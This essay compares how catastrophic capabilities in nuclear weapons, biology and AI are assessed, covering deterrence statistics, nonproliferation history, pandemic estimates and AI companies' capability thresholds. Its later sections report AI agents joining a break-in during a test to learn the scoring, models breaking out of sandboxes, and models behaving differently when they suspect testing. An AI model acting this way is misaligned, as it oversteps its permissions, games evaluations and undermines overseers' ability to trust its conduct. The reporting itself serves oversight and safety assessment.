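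A statistically insignificant result does not show that deterrence fails. The dispute continues because the deterrent effect reappears under a different method of accounting for lasting differences between pairs of states. That method also weakens Bell and Miller's finding that nuclear states get into more small conflicts with non-nuclear opponents.

Nuclear rivals may also shift their fighting to other countries. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan 2026) finds that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly, for instance by arming opposite sides in another country's war. A count of direct wars alone leaves out this harm, which fell mostly on people in countries without nuclear weapons.

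### What 81 quiet years prove

If the annual risk of nuclear use had been 3.6 per cent, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would have been about 5 per cent (0.964 to the power of 81). The record of 81 years without nuclear use is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any annual risk up to about 3.6 per cent.

| Annual hazard | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of nuclear use in the next 100 years |
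|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

The record rules out an annual hazard of 10 per cent, which some frightened people in the 1950s would have found believable. But it is consistent both with a hazard low enough that the world will probably get through the next century and with one high enough that it almost certainly will not. Additional quiet years lower the upper limit only slowly. The 37 quiet years that Barrett and colleagues used in their model gave a limit of about 8 per cent, and a record more than twice as long has roughly halved that limit.

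The limit applies to the use of even one weapon. If one such use in ten led to a global catastrophe, the limit for catastrophe would be 0.36 per cent a year. The calculation also assumes the same risk every year, although October 1962 may have been more dangerous than the whole of the 1990s. The past average could therefore understate the risk in coming years if they resembled 1962.

Going 81 years without nuclear war is still some evidence that the annual risk is low. Someone who initially thought annual risks of 0.1 per cent and 2 per cent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by 4.7 to one, because such a long run without war is that much more likely at the lower risk.

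Some philosophers think even this conclusion is too strong. Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 2 per cent annual hazard of a nuclear war that kills everyone. After 81 years, about 195 planets would have had no such war, and everyone still alive would live on one of them and see a record of unbroken nuclear peace. They would see the same record if the hazard were 0.1 per cent, so on this view they could learn nothing from it about which hazard they faced. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

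The selection effect is much weaker for a war with survivors. If a nuclear war killed 15 per cent of a planet's people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, most people in the 2 per cent case would live on planets that had been through a war. A record without one would then favour the lower hazard by 4.2 to one, compared with 4.7 to one if there were no selection effect. If a war killed 90 per cent, the odds would be 1.4 to one. Since researchers doubt that nuclear war would kill everyone, the selection effect probably removes only part of the evidence.

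An example from the philosopher John Leslie counts against even the strong version. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner from close range and all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he would be foolish to conclude that his survival needs no explanation. He should suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, people who find themselves alive after 81 years could reasonably suspect that the hazard was low.

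Another reply is the self-indication assumption, which holds that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who might have existed. More people are alive if the hazard is low, so being alive is evidence that it is low. This evidence exactly cancels the selection effect and restores the odds of 4.7 to one.

Experts disagree about whether to accept the self-indication assumption, and the choice can greatly change an estimate. *Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) considers the related question of whether humanity will last long enough to produce a million times as many people as it would if it died out soon. Someone begins with even odds and then learns that they are among the early humans. One traditional argument cuts the chance of long survival to about one in a million. If there are many civilisations in the universe and any share of them may be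 long-lived, the chance is about 7 per cent. Under the self-indication assumption, it stays at 50 per cent. The three physicists disagree with each other about the assumption. An assessor does better to study crises and false alarms, which leave witnesses whether or not the assumption is right.

### Judging a weapon before it exists

The first threat assessment about nuclear weapons was badly wrong. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive. Fear that Hitler would get a bomb first drove the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one.

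Germany never came close to building a bomb. Its army decided early in 1942 that a bomb could not affect the war, and its physicists spent the following years trying and failing to build a working reactor. Allied investigators learned this in late 1944, when they found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned because his reason for working there was gone. Nearly everyone else stayed, and Bostrom notes that they continued after Germany's defeat, even though many had justified their work by the danger of a German bomb.

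The Allies' original fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because a 5 per cent chance of Hitler being the only ruler with nuclear weapons justified a very expensive precaution. But they judged German capability mainly by the talent of German scientists, when industrial effort mattered at least as much. By the time better intelligence arrived, the Manhattan Project, which had begun as a precaution, had thousands of workers and a nearly finished bomb that could be used against another enemy, Japan.

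The Manhattan Project's scientists did better on Teller's question of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work, told his superior about the possibility and ordered further calculations. A fire spreads only if the burning part heats its surroundings faster than it loses energy. The physicists found that very hot air would radiate energy away faster than its nitrogen nuclei could release it by fusing, so the reaction would die out. Consistent with their finding, the first nuclear test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere.

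A later calculation underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that the United States conducted at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Bostrom recounts that the designers expected 6 megatons, with a range from 4 to 8, and got 15. They had assumed that only the lithium-6 in the bomb would contribute, but fast neutrons also split the lithium-7, producing tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuels the explosion. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

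The range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed for uncertainty in the quantities the designers had considered, but not for a reaction they had left out. This is a general problem with very small estimates of risk. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such calculation in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and in those cases the chance of disaster is actually 1 per cent. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure.

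The two calculations are too different to support the conclusion that physicists get half of these questions wrong. The atmospheric calculation assumed the conditions most favorable to the reaction and still found that it would die out, whereas the Castle Bravo designers were trying to predict an exact yield. Bostrom still thinks it was lucky that the mistake came in 1954 and not in 1945.

### Secrecy and international control

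Szilard tried to keep the bomb from spreading before anyone had built one. He patented the chain reaction and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Early in 1939, when experiments suggested that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, he asked other physicists not to publish. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and as with the unilateralist's curse, one refusal was enough to defeat the plan. Joliot-Curie published his measurements in April, and within days the German chemist Paul Harteck wrote to his country's War Office about nuclear explosives.

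Secrecy worked better once the war had started. In 1940 American journals began to hold back papers on fission, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a result showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. A German team tested impure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, and chose heavy water, which was scarce. But withholding papers can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

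After the war the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. A group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded in March 1946 that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, because national rivals would still be running the dangerous plants. It recommended an international authority that would control uranium mines, enrichment and the production of plutonium. Any government that opened its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, and nobody would have to judge its intent.

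Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, no country could veto punishments, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of all bombs first, and controls later. Each side was asking the other to trust it while defenceless for a time. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

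Stalin had already ordered a bomb, so a fairer plan might have failed too. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Spies had helped, but Bostrom cites the historian David Holloway's judgement that Soviet scientists would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Secrecy and diplomacy delayed the Soviet bomb by a few years at most, which suggests that the difficulty of making the weapon did much to slow its spread afterwards.

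### Why the holders stayed few and visible

Nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are much harder to get than a design. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California hired young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a design that experts thought would probably work, but they had no plutonium to build it with. Because these materials are scarce, governments can guard them and inspectors can measure them.

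Making the nuclear material for a bomb used to require enormous plants. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and one of its enrichment buildings in Tennessee was about half a mile long. Only a state could build on that scale, and spy planes and satellites later made such sites hard to hide. Modern centrifuges need much less space and electricity, so size is now less of an obstacle to building a plant or hiding it.

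A government that wants to be sure its bomb works usually has to test it. The United States learned of the first Soviet test within days, after one of its aircraft collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific in September 1949. The CIA had thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in 1953. Instruments have since detected all six North Korean tests. Very small explosions are harder to identify from abroad. The Arms Control Association reports that American and Chinese officials met quietly during 2026 to discuss American allegations that China has resumed testing.

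The high cost of nuclear weapons kept out private groups and gave governments a reason to hesitate. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, more than $30 billion in today's money. Aum Shinrikyo, which had more money than most cults, bought a remote sheep station in Australia, apparently in part because it hoped to find uranium there, but got no nearer to a bomb. Spending on a large scale also leaves traces in purchases, payrolls and construction.

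Finally, ordinary life does not depend on the most dangerous steps in making a nuclear weapon. Hardly any civilian business needs weapons-grade uranium, or explosives shaped to compress a metal sphere. Governments could therefore restrict weapons work without giving up nuclear electricity, and an unusual equipment order was likely to attract attention. Civilian and weapons work still overlapped in places. After India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor in its 1974 test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules.

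Most of these conditions come from the physics and engineering of nuclear weapons. Another technology could lack all of them, as the easily made nuclear bombs in Bostrom's thought experiment do, and good policy would then have much less to rely on.

| Condition | How it kept holders few | How it kept them visible | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | A design is useless without it | Inspectors can weigh and seal it | Guards were poor at some former Soviet sites in the 1990s |
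| Large plants | Only states could build them | Aircraft and satellites can photograph them | Iran hid centrifuge plants until 2002 and 2009 |
| Detectable tests | Testing invites sanctions or attack | Explosions release dust and shake the ground | South Africa built six bombs without a nuclear test |
| High cost | Private groups could not afford a programme | Big budgets and workforces leave traces | Pakistan and North Korea paid despite their poverty |
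| Limited civilian overlap | Governments could restrict weapons work and keep nuclear power | Unusual purchases stand out | India used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes |

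## How are catastrophic capabilities in biology and AI assessed today?

Almost none of the conditions that kept nuclear weapons limited to a few known owners apply to a dangerous virus. A virus copies itself, so nobody needs a stockpile of scarce material. A laboratory that could make one looks much like a vaccine laboratory and costs far less than an enrichment plant. Seismic monitoring would not detect a test, and even an attack might at first be mistaken for a natural outbreak.

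AI's availability is harder to assess. Training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and data centres large enough to see in satellite images. But the finished model is a computer file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it for almost nothing and run it on rented machines.

| Condition | Dangerous viruses | Training a leading AI model | Copying and running one |
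|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | No | Yes, advanced chips | No, once the file is public |
| Large plants | No | Yes, data centres | No |
| Detectable tests | No | No | No |
| High cost | Low and falling | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Low |
| Limited civilian overlap | No, medicine uses the same skills | No, the same model writes software and letters | No |

### Esvelt's estimate

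Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has tried to estimate how many people could make a pandemic virus. In written testimony to Congress, he said that as far as anyone knew, no actor had access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands were likely to gain access in the near future (Esvelt, 2021). In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, he estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skill to assemble the simplest viruses from published genetic sequences (Esvelt, 2022).

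He started from the roughly 2,500 virology doctorates that American universities had awarded in 20 years. He judged that at least three times as many scientists in related fields had the same skills, which brings the American total to 10,000. He also judged that the United States trains about a third of such scientists, which brings the worldwide total to about 30,000. Both multipliers are round numbers. If the related fields supplied only as many skilled people as virology did, the worldwide total would be about 15,000.

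Esvelt says these scientists did not yet have a catastrophic capability, because nobody knew of a virus likely to start a new pandemic. Ever since scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, more people have been able to make it than can order a nuclear launch, but people now have some immunity to related strains. Esvelt expects that if someone identified a virus without this limitation and published its sequence, many thousands of people could make it immediately.

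States acquired nuclear weapons one at a time, over decades, but a single biology publication could give 30,000 skilled people a catastrophic capability on the same day. Whoever publishes it might be trying to prevent a pandemic. When Esvelt wrote, researchers funded by the US Agency for International Development (USAID) were looking for animal viruses that could spread among people, and planned to publish a list ranked by threat. USAID closed its virus-hunting programme in 2023.

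Some virologists doubt that anyone could compile a reliable list of viruses capable of causing a pandemic, because laboratory results are a poor guide to how a virus will spread among people. Esvelt himself notes that it would be easy to fake evidence that a new virus could cause a pandemic. He concludes that others might not believe a rogue state that claimed to have one. The ease of faking evidence also means that attackers could not trust every claim they read.

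A doctorate doesn't guarantee success either. Seiichi Endo, who ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, was a graduate-trained virologist, and his attacks harmed nobody. But Esvelt takes Endo as evidence that people with scientific training, money and a wish to commit mass murder exist, and thinks someone with his education and resources could do much more today. Aum's failures had as much to do with its organisation as with the biology of the 1990s, so better techniques would have prevented only some of them.

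Very few of the 30,000 would want to use a pandemic virus. Esvelt estimates that there are more than 1,000 "zealots" worldwide, his word for people who would seek such a weapon in order to use it. If there were exactly 1,000, and they were no more common among virologists than among everyone else, the chance that at least one of the 30,000 was a zealot would be about 0.4 per cent. But 1,000 is his minimum, and zealots may train as virologists in order to make such a weapon. The number of people with the skill is also growing. Esvelt finds that advances made in leading laboratories have typically become accessible to undergraduates after five years, and to high-school students after 12 or 13.

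Even a successful attack might fall well short of Bostrom's threshold. Fifteen per cent of humanity is about 80 times the 15 million deaths that the World Health Organization estimated COVID-19 had caused by the end of 2021. Esvelt worries more about someone releasing several viruses together, which might stop essential workers from supplying food, water and power. He does not think this is especially likely, but argues that the world cannot tolerate even a tiny chance of it.

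That reasoning sounds like the one percent doctrine, but an ordinary calculation of expected loss would also justify his proposals. He wants companies that make DNA to order to check every customer and every sequence, which he thinks could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, from 30,000 people to 300. He also wants better protective equipment and early detection of new diseases. He expects the whole programme to cost a tiny fraction of existing defence budgets, so even a small chance of a pandemic that killed tens of millions would be enough to justify it.

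### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Esvelt, published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. All known organisms, for example, build their proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed.

The scientists argued that immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it escaped and found enough food, people might be unable to stop it spreading. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away. They asked that nobody try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe, and they asked funders not to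 pay for such work.

Intent matters little in this argument. A laboratory that made mirror bacteria to produce medicines would create the same danger as one that made them as a weapon, because the harm would come from an escape. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells for peaceful reasons. An assessor therefore needs to find out only whether a laboratory is making progress, not why it is doing the work.

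The evidence is theoretical because the only direct test would be to make the organism. Some scientists who work with mirror-image molecules think a whole mirror bacterium is so far off that restrictions now would mainly delay useful research, such as work on mirror-image drugs that could last longer in the body. The 38 wanted to protect work on such molecules, which cannot reproduce, but the same techniques could help researchers build a mirror cell, so scientists disagree about which research to restrict.

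Restraint is more likely to work for mirror cells than it was for fission, which Szilard tried to keep secret. A single publication was enough to defeat his effort, but building a mirror cell would take years of expensive work in several fields, and a handful of funders could slow it greatly by refusing to pay for it. Mirror cells are also easier to give up because nobody has made one and no company depends on them. Restraint could still fail if a government decided to make one.

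### Thresholds for AI models

An AI company may have hundreds of millions of users, and it knows little about what most of them intend. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore test what a model can do before releasing it, and choose safeguards based on the results. Similarly, inspectors count uranium because this does not require them to identify an enemy first.

Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to the system card, in which the company reports its tests of the model. The company called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could make attackers with plenty of resources considerably more capable.

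Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers the next version, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic again decided was below the CB-2 threshold. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that decision. It describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and use a new weapon. MCNAIR found that the decision depended heavily on tests run by people. These tests are too slow and expensive to repeat easily for every new version.

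Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons between the June and September decisions, so the two decisions were not about exactly the same threshold. The updated threshold appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, the company replaced simpler definitions with more detailed ones. The added precision should help outside reviewers.

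Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, also stayed below CB-2. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes the new system card, teams of experts used the model on difficult research problems. In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to repeat without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

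The commentary accepts Anthropic's decision but objects that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. Outsiders don't know, for example, whether a feasibility score of 5 or a saving of 30 working days would have been enough, so they cannot tell whether Mythos 5.2 was far below the threshold or just under it. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, a company could also decide every time that the latest step was too small to matter.

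OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has capability levels named High and Critical. On 1 September 2026 the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cyber attacks. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at Critical also need them during development, because such a model could do damage while the company was still testing it.

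Anthropic and OpenAI disagree on what belongs in the most serious category. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic leaves cyber attacks out of its core list of catastrophic threats because it considers them not catastrophic enough by themselves. The commentary calls this odd. A cyber attack that shut down hospitals and power stations could kill many people, but it would probably have to keep them shut for months, in many countries, to reach Bostrom's threshold. OpenAI's label describes the model's skill at breaking into computers, not how many people an attack would kill.

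A threshold can also apply to a capability that does not exist yet. Anthropic has another threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research, and it covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. Because Anthropic is forecasting its own products, it has better information than Cold War analysts had when they forecast Soviet missiles from outside, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer.

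### How intent comes back in

When a company decides that a model would be dangerous if misused, it also has to decide who can be trusted with it. Anthropic sells one model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI likewise said it would limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

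Much of the protection comes from having fewer users, whether or not the company can judge their character. If 100 million people used a public model and one in a million would misuse it badly, there would be 100 dangerous users. Restricting the model to 50,000 people picked at random would reduce that to an average of 0.05. In practice people choose to apply, and dangerous people may be especially keen to do so. If they were 20 times as common among successful applicants as among the public, the average would be one.

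Checking credentials could even select for skill, because a programme for biologists admits the people who could make the best use of a dangerous answer. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development, though the scientists may have had other aims. The American army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed a check of his qualifications.

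Companies therefore look at users' behaviour as well. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic monitors usage across many requests for patterns of misuse. Fifty questions about a toxin over a month may reveal a plan that would be hard to see in any one of them. This resembles the old search for signs of intent, except that the company already knows the capability is dangerous and has a record of what each user asked.

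Safeguards that filter requests by subject alone block a lot of legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still blocking sensitive work in virology and toxicology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before, but these figures cannot confirm that, because fewer blocks could mean either that the filters have become more accurate or that they miss more harmful requests.

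A filter also works only if it is switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological filters were missing from those chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Someone who looked up the model's official level during that time would have overestimated the protection in place.

### How much does AI help a novice?

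Thresholds depend on estimates of uplift, and most evidence of uplift comes from written questions. But a model may explain a procedure perfectly to someone who then makes mistakes carrying it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how LLM assistance affected performance in a real laboratory, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

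The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and the other 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent).

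AI made more difference to some of the smaller steps. About 69 per cent of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group got further on average in every task. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

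So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. If AI had really raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The result makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

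The trial shows much less about the models of 2026. The newest model it included was Claude Opus 4.1, which was released four days before the trial ended. Anthropic has since released models that it considers close to a threshold it thought earlier ones were clearly below. People have also had another year to learn how to use the models, and 40 per cent of the trial's AI group never uploaded a picture. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so it is unknown how much they help a novice with laboratory work. The benefit might still be small, because better answers do not improve a novice's manual skill.

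The trial also did not show whether anyone could carry out a whole project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did the steps as separate tasks. All the participants were novices. Anthropic's CB-2 is about what a model could do for a well-resourced team, and a model that barely helps a novice might still save a virologist months of work.

### How long can a few companies keep it?

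A company can screen users only while it controls the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can then run the model without filters or monitoring. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best of these open models were about four months behind the best models overall.

If that average held for cyber attacks, an open model could match Astra around the beginning of 2027. The monopoly on this capability might then last only four months before anyone with suitable hardware could have it. By comparison, the United States was the only state with the atomic bomb for four years before a second state built one.

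The general lag reflects overall ability and may not hold for every skill. An open model can catch up in mathematics while remaining poor at virology. Its developers may have left dangerous material out of the training data, or they may lack the secret tests, expert advice and specialised practice that produced the skill in the best models. The lag could also be shorter for a particular dangerous task, because someone might improve an open model at that task without matching the best models at anything else.

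Copying can shorten it too. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. According to Help Net Security, the company claims its current protections cut the data that copiers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. A copier who still gets a tenth of the data may just need more time or more accounts.

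Anthropic first released models with its strongest biological safeguards in May 2025. By the autumn of 2026, it was treating even Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of its smaller models, as having reached CB-1. If open models lag by four months, some as generally capable as those of May 2025 would have been available by September 2025. No known biological attack followed, which is mildly reassuring about CB-1 but is not evidence about CB-2.

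Evidence also takes time to produce. The uplift trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared almost six months later. If open models trail by four months, a government that waited for such a trial before acting might learn that a model was dangerous only after anyone could download similar ones.

The spread of open models also gives each company an excuse to release its own. *Anthropic Risk Report* estimates both the total risk from Anthropic's models and the risk they add, given what other companies have already released. The second estimate is useful for deciding whether to release one more model. But if ten companies each show that they add little risk beyond what the other nine have created, the total could still be large, and no company would have a reason to stop.

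### Can an AI system be a holder?

Sotos considers when an AI system could itself be the danger, rather than a tool used by a dangerous person. He compares a system with no connection to the world to a patient who is conscious but cannot move or speak. Such a system could not hurt anyone, however clever or malicious it was. The threat comes from what people connect it to, such as weapons, laboratories, power grids or simply a way of talking to people.

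On this view, an AI system becomes a holder when it has both the skill to cause a catastrophe and enough access to carry it out. Intelligence alone is a poor measure. Sotos points out that snakes, with their tiny brains, kill about 100,000 people a year. An assessor should therefore list the accounts, machines and people a system can reach, and the owner can shorten that list without understanding the system's aims. Both steps are difficult because a system that is good at hacking can extend its own access.

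Sotos uses words like "malevolent" for how a machine's behaviour would look to its victims, though the cause might be only a badly specified goal. To predict that behaviour, an assessor needs to know only whether the system reliably works towards some result in many different situations, and what it will do to people in the way. The assessor does not have to settle whether the machine wants anything in the way a person does.

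Harm can occur without any wish to destroy. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined a break-in at the company Hugging Face during a test, apparently to find out how the test was scored. An assessor looking for hostility towards Hugging Face would probably have found none.

Companies can test a model's tendencies in a way that nobody can test a president's. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weak sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of all tasks, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but a model with a 3.1 per cent chance of doing this on each task would have about a 96 per cent chance of doing it at least once in 100 tasks.

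The new model also suspected that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A model may behave better when it suspects a test than it otherwise would. Researchers can examine some of a model's internal workings, but this science is young and they cannot yet confidently identify a model's plans this way.

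It is also unclear how to count AI systems. A company may run a million copies of one model, which Sotos's formula would count as a million holders if they acted independently. But the copies share the same weights, so a situation that causes one to misbehave may do the same to the rest. They may therefore be closer to one holder for estimating how often something goes wrong, but their number still matters for estimating the damage, especially if they can cooperate.

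### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most advanced AI work would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. People who find the comparison useful often point out that AI chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and can be counted, so an agency could track who has enough of them to train a leading model.

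According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page kept by a software vendor, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 after a directive under US export controls, a type of rule that also covers nuclear equipment. By 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again described Fable 5 as a model for general use.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes the comparison further. It argues that rival states could deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. States would not have to trust each other's intentions, but they would have to judge from outside how close a rival was to succeeding, as Israel tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. Better software could bring a project much closer without any new buildings, and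 a government that feared losing its data centres would have good reason to hide them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think comparing AI to nuclear weapons is mostly misleading. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nuclear power is a better comparison for accidents with ordinary AI products. They doubt that governments could keep powerful models in a few hands for long, and warn that trying would concentrate power and leave society unprepared when the attempt failed. They would put more effort into making society resilient, for instance by fixing weak computer systems.

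Limiting who can use a general AI model gives up far more benefit than limiting who can have a nuclear bomb, because the model is useful to nearly everyone who has it and a bomb can only destroy. Open models lag closed ones by only a short time, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about keeping models scarce. The nuclear comparison still works better for training models than for using them, because the chips and data centres needed for training are scarce and visible in roughly the way enrichment plants are.

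Esvelt defends a narrower version of the nuclear comparison for biology. He argues that restrictions on nuclear materials did not stop countries from building nuclear power stations, and that modest restrictions on pandemic research need not hold back medicine. But he does not think deterrence would work for biology as it does for nuclear weapons. In his view, a powerful state would have no use for a pandemic virus because it would also kill that state's citizens, and a zealot who wants everyone to die cannot be deterred.

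Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers says each round has left fewer and subtler ones. Mozilla can send repairs to users within days, whereas making and distributing a vaccine against a new virus would take months. A model that was equally good at attack and defence in both fields could therefore improve computer security while increasing the danger to people from new viruses.
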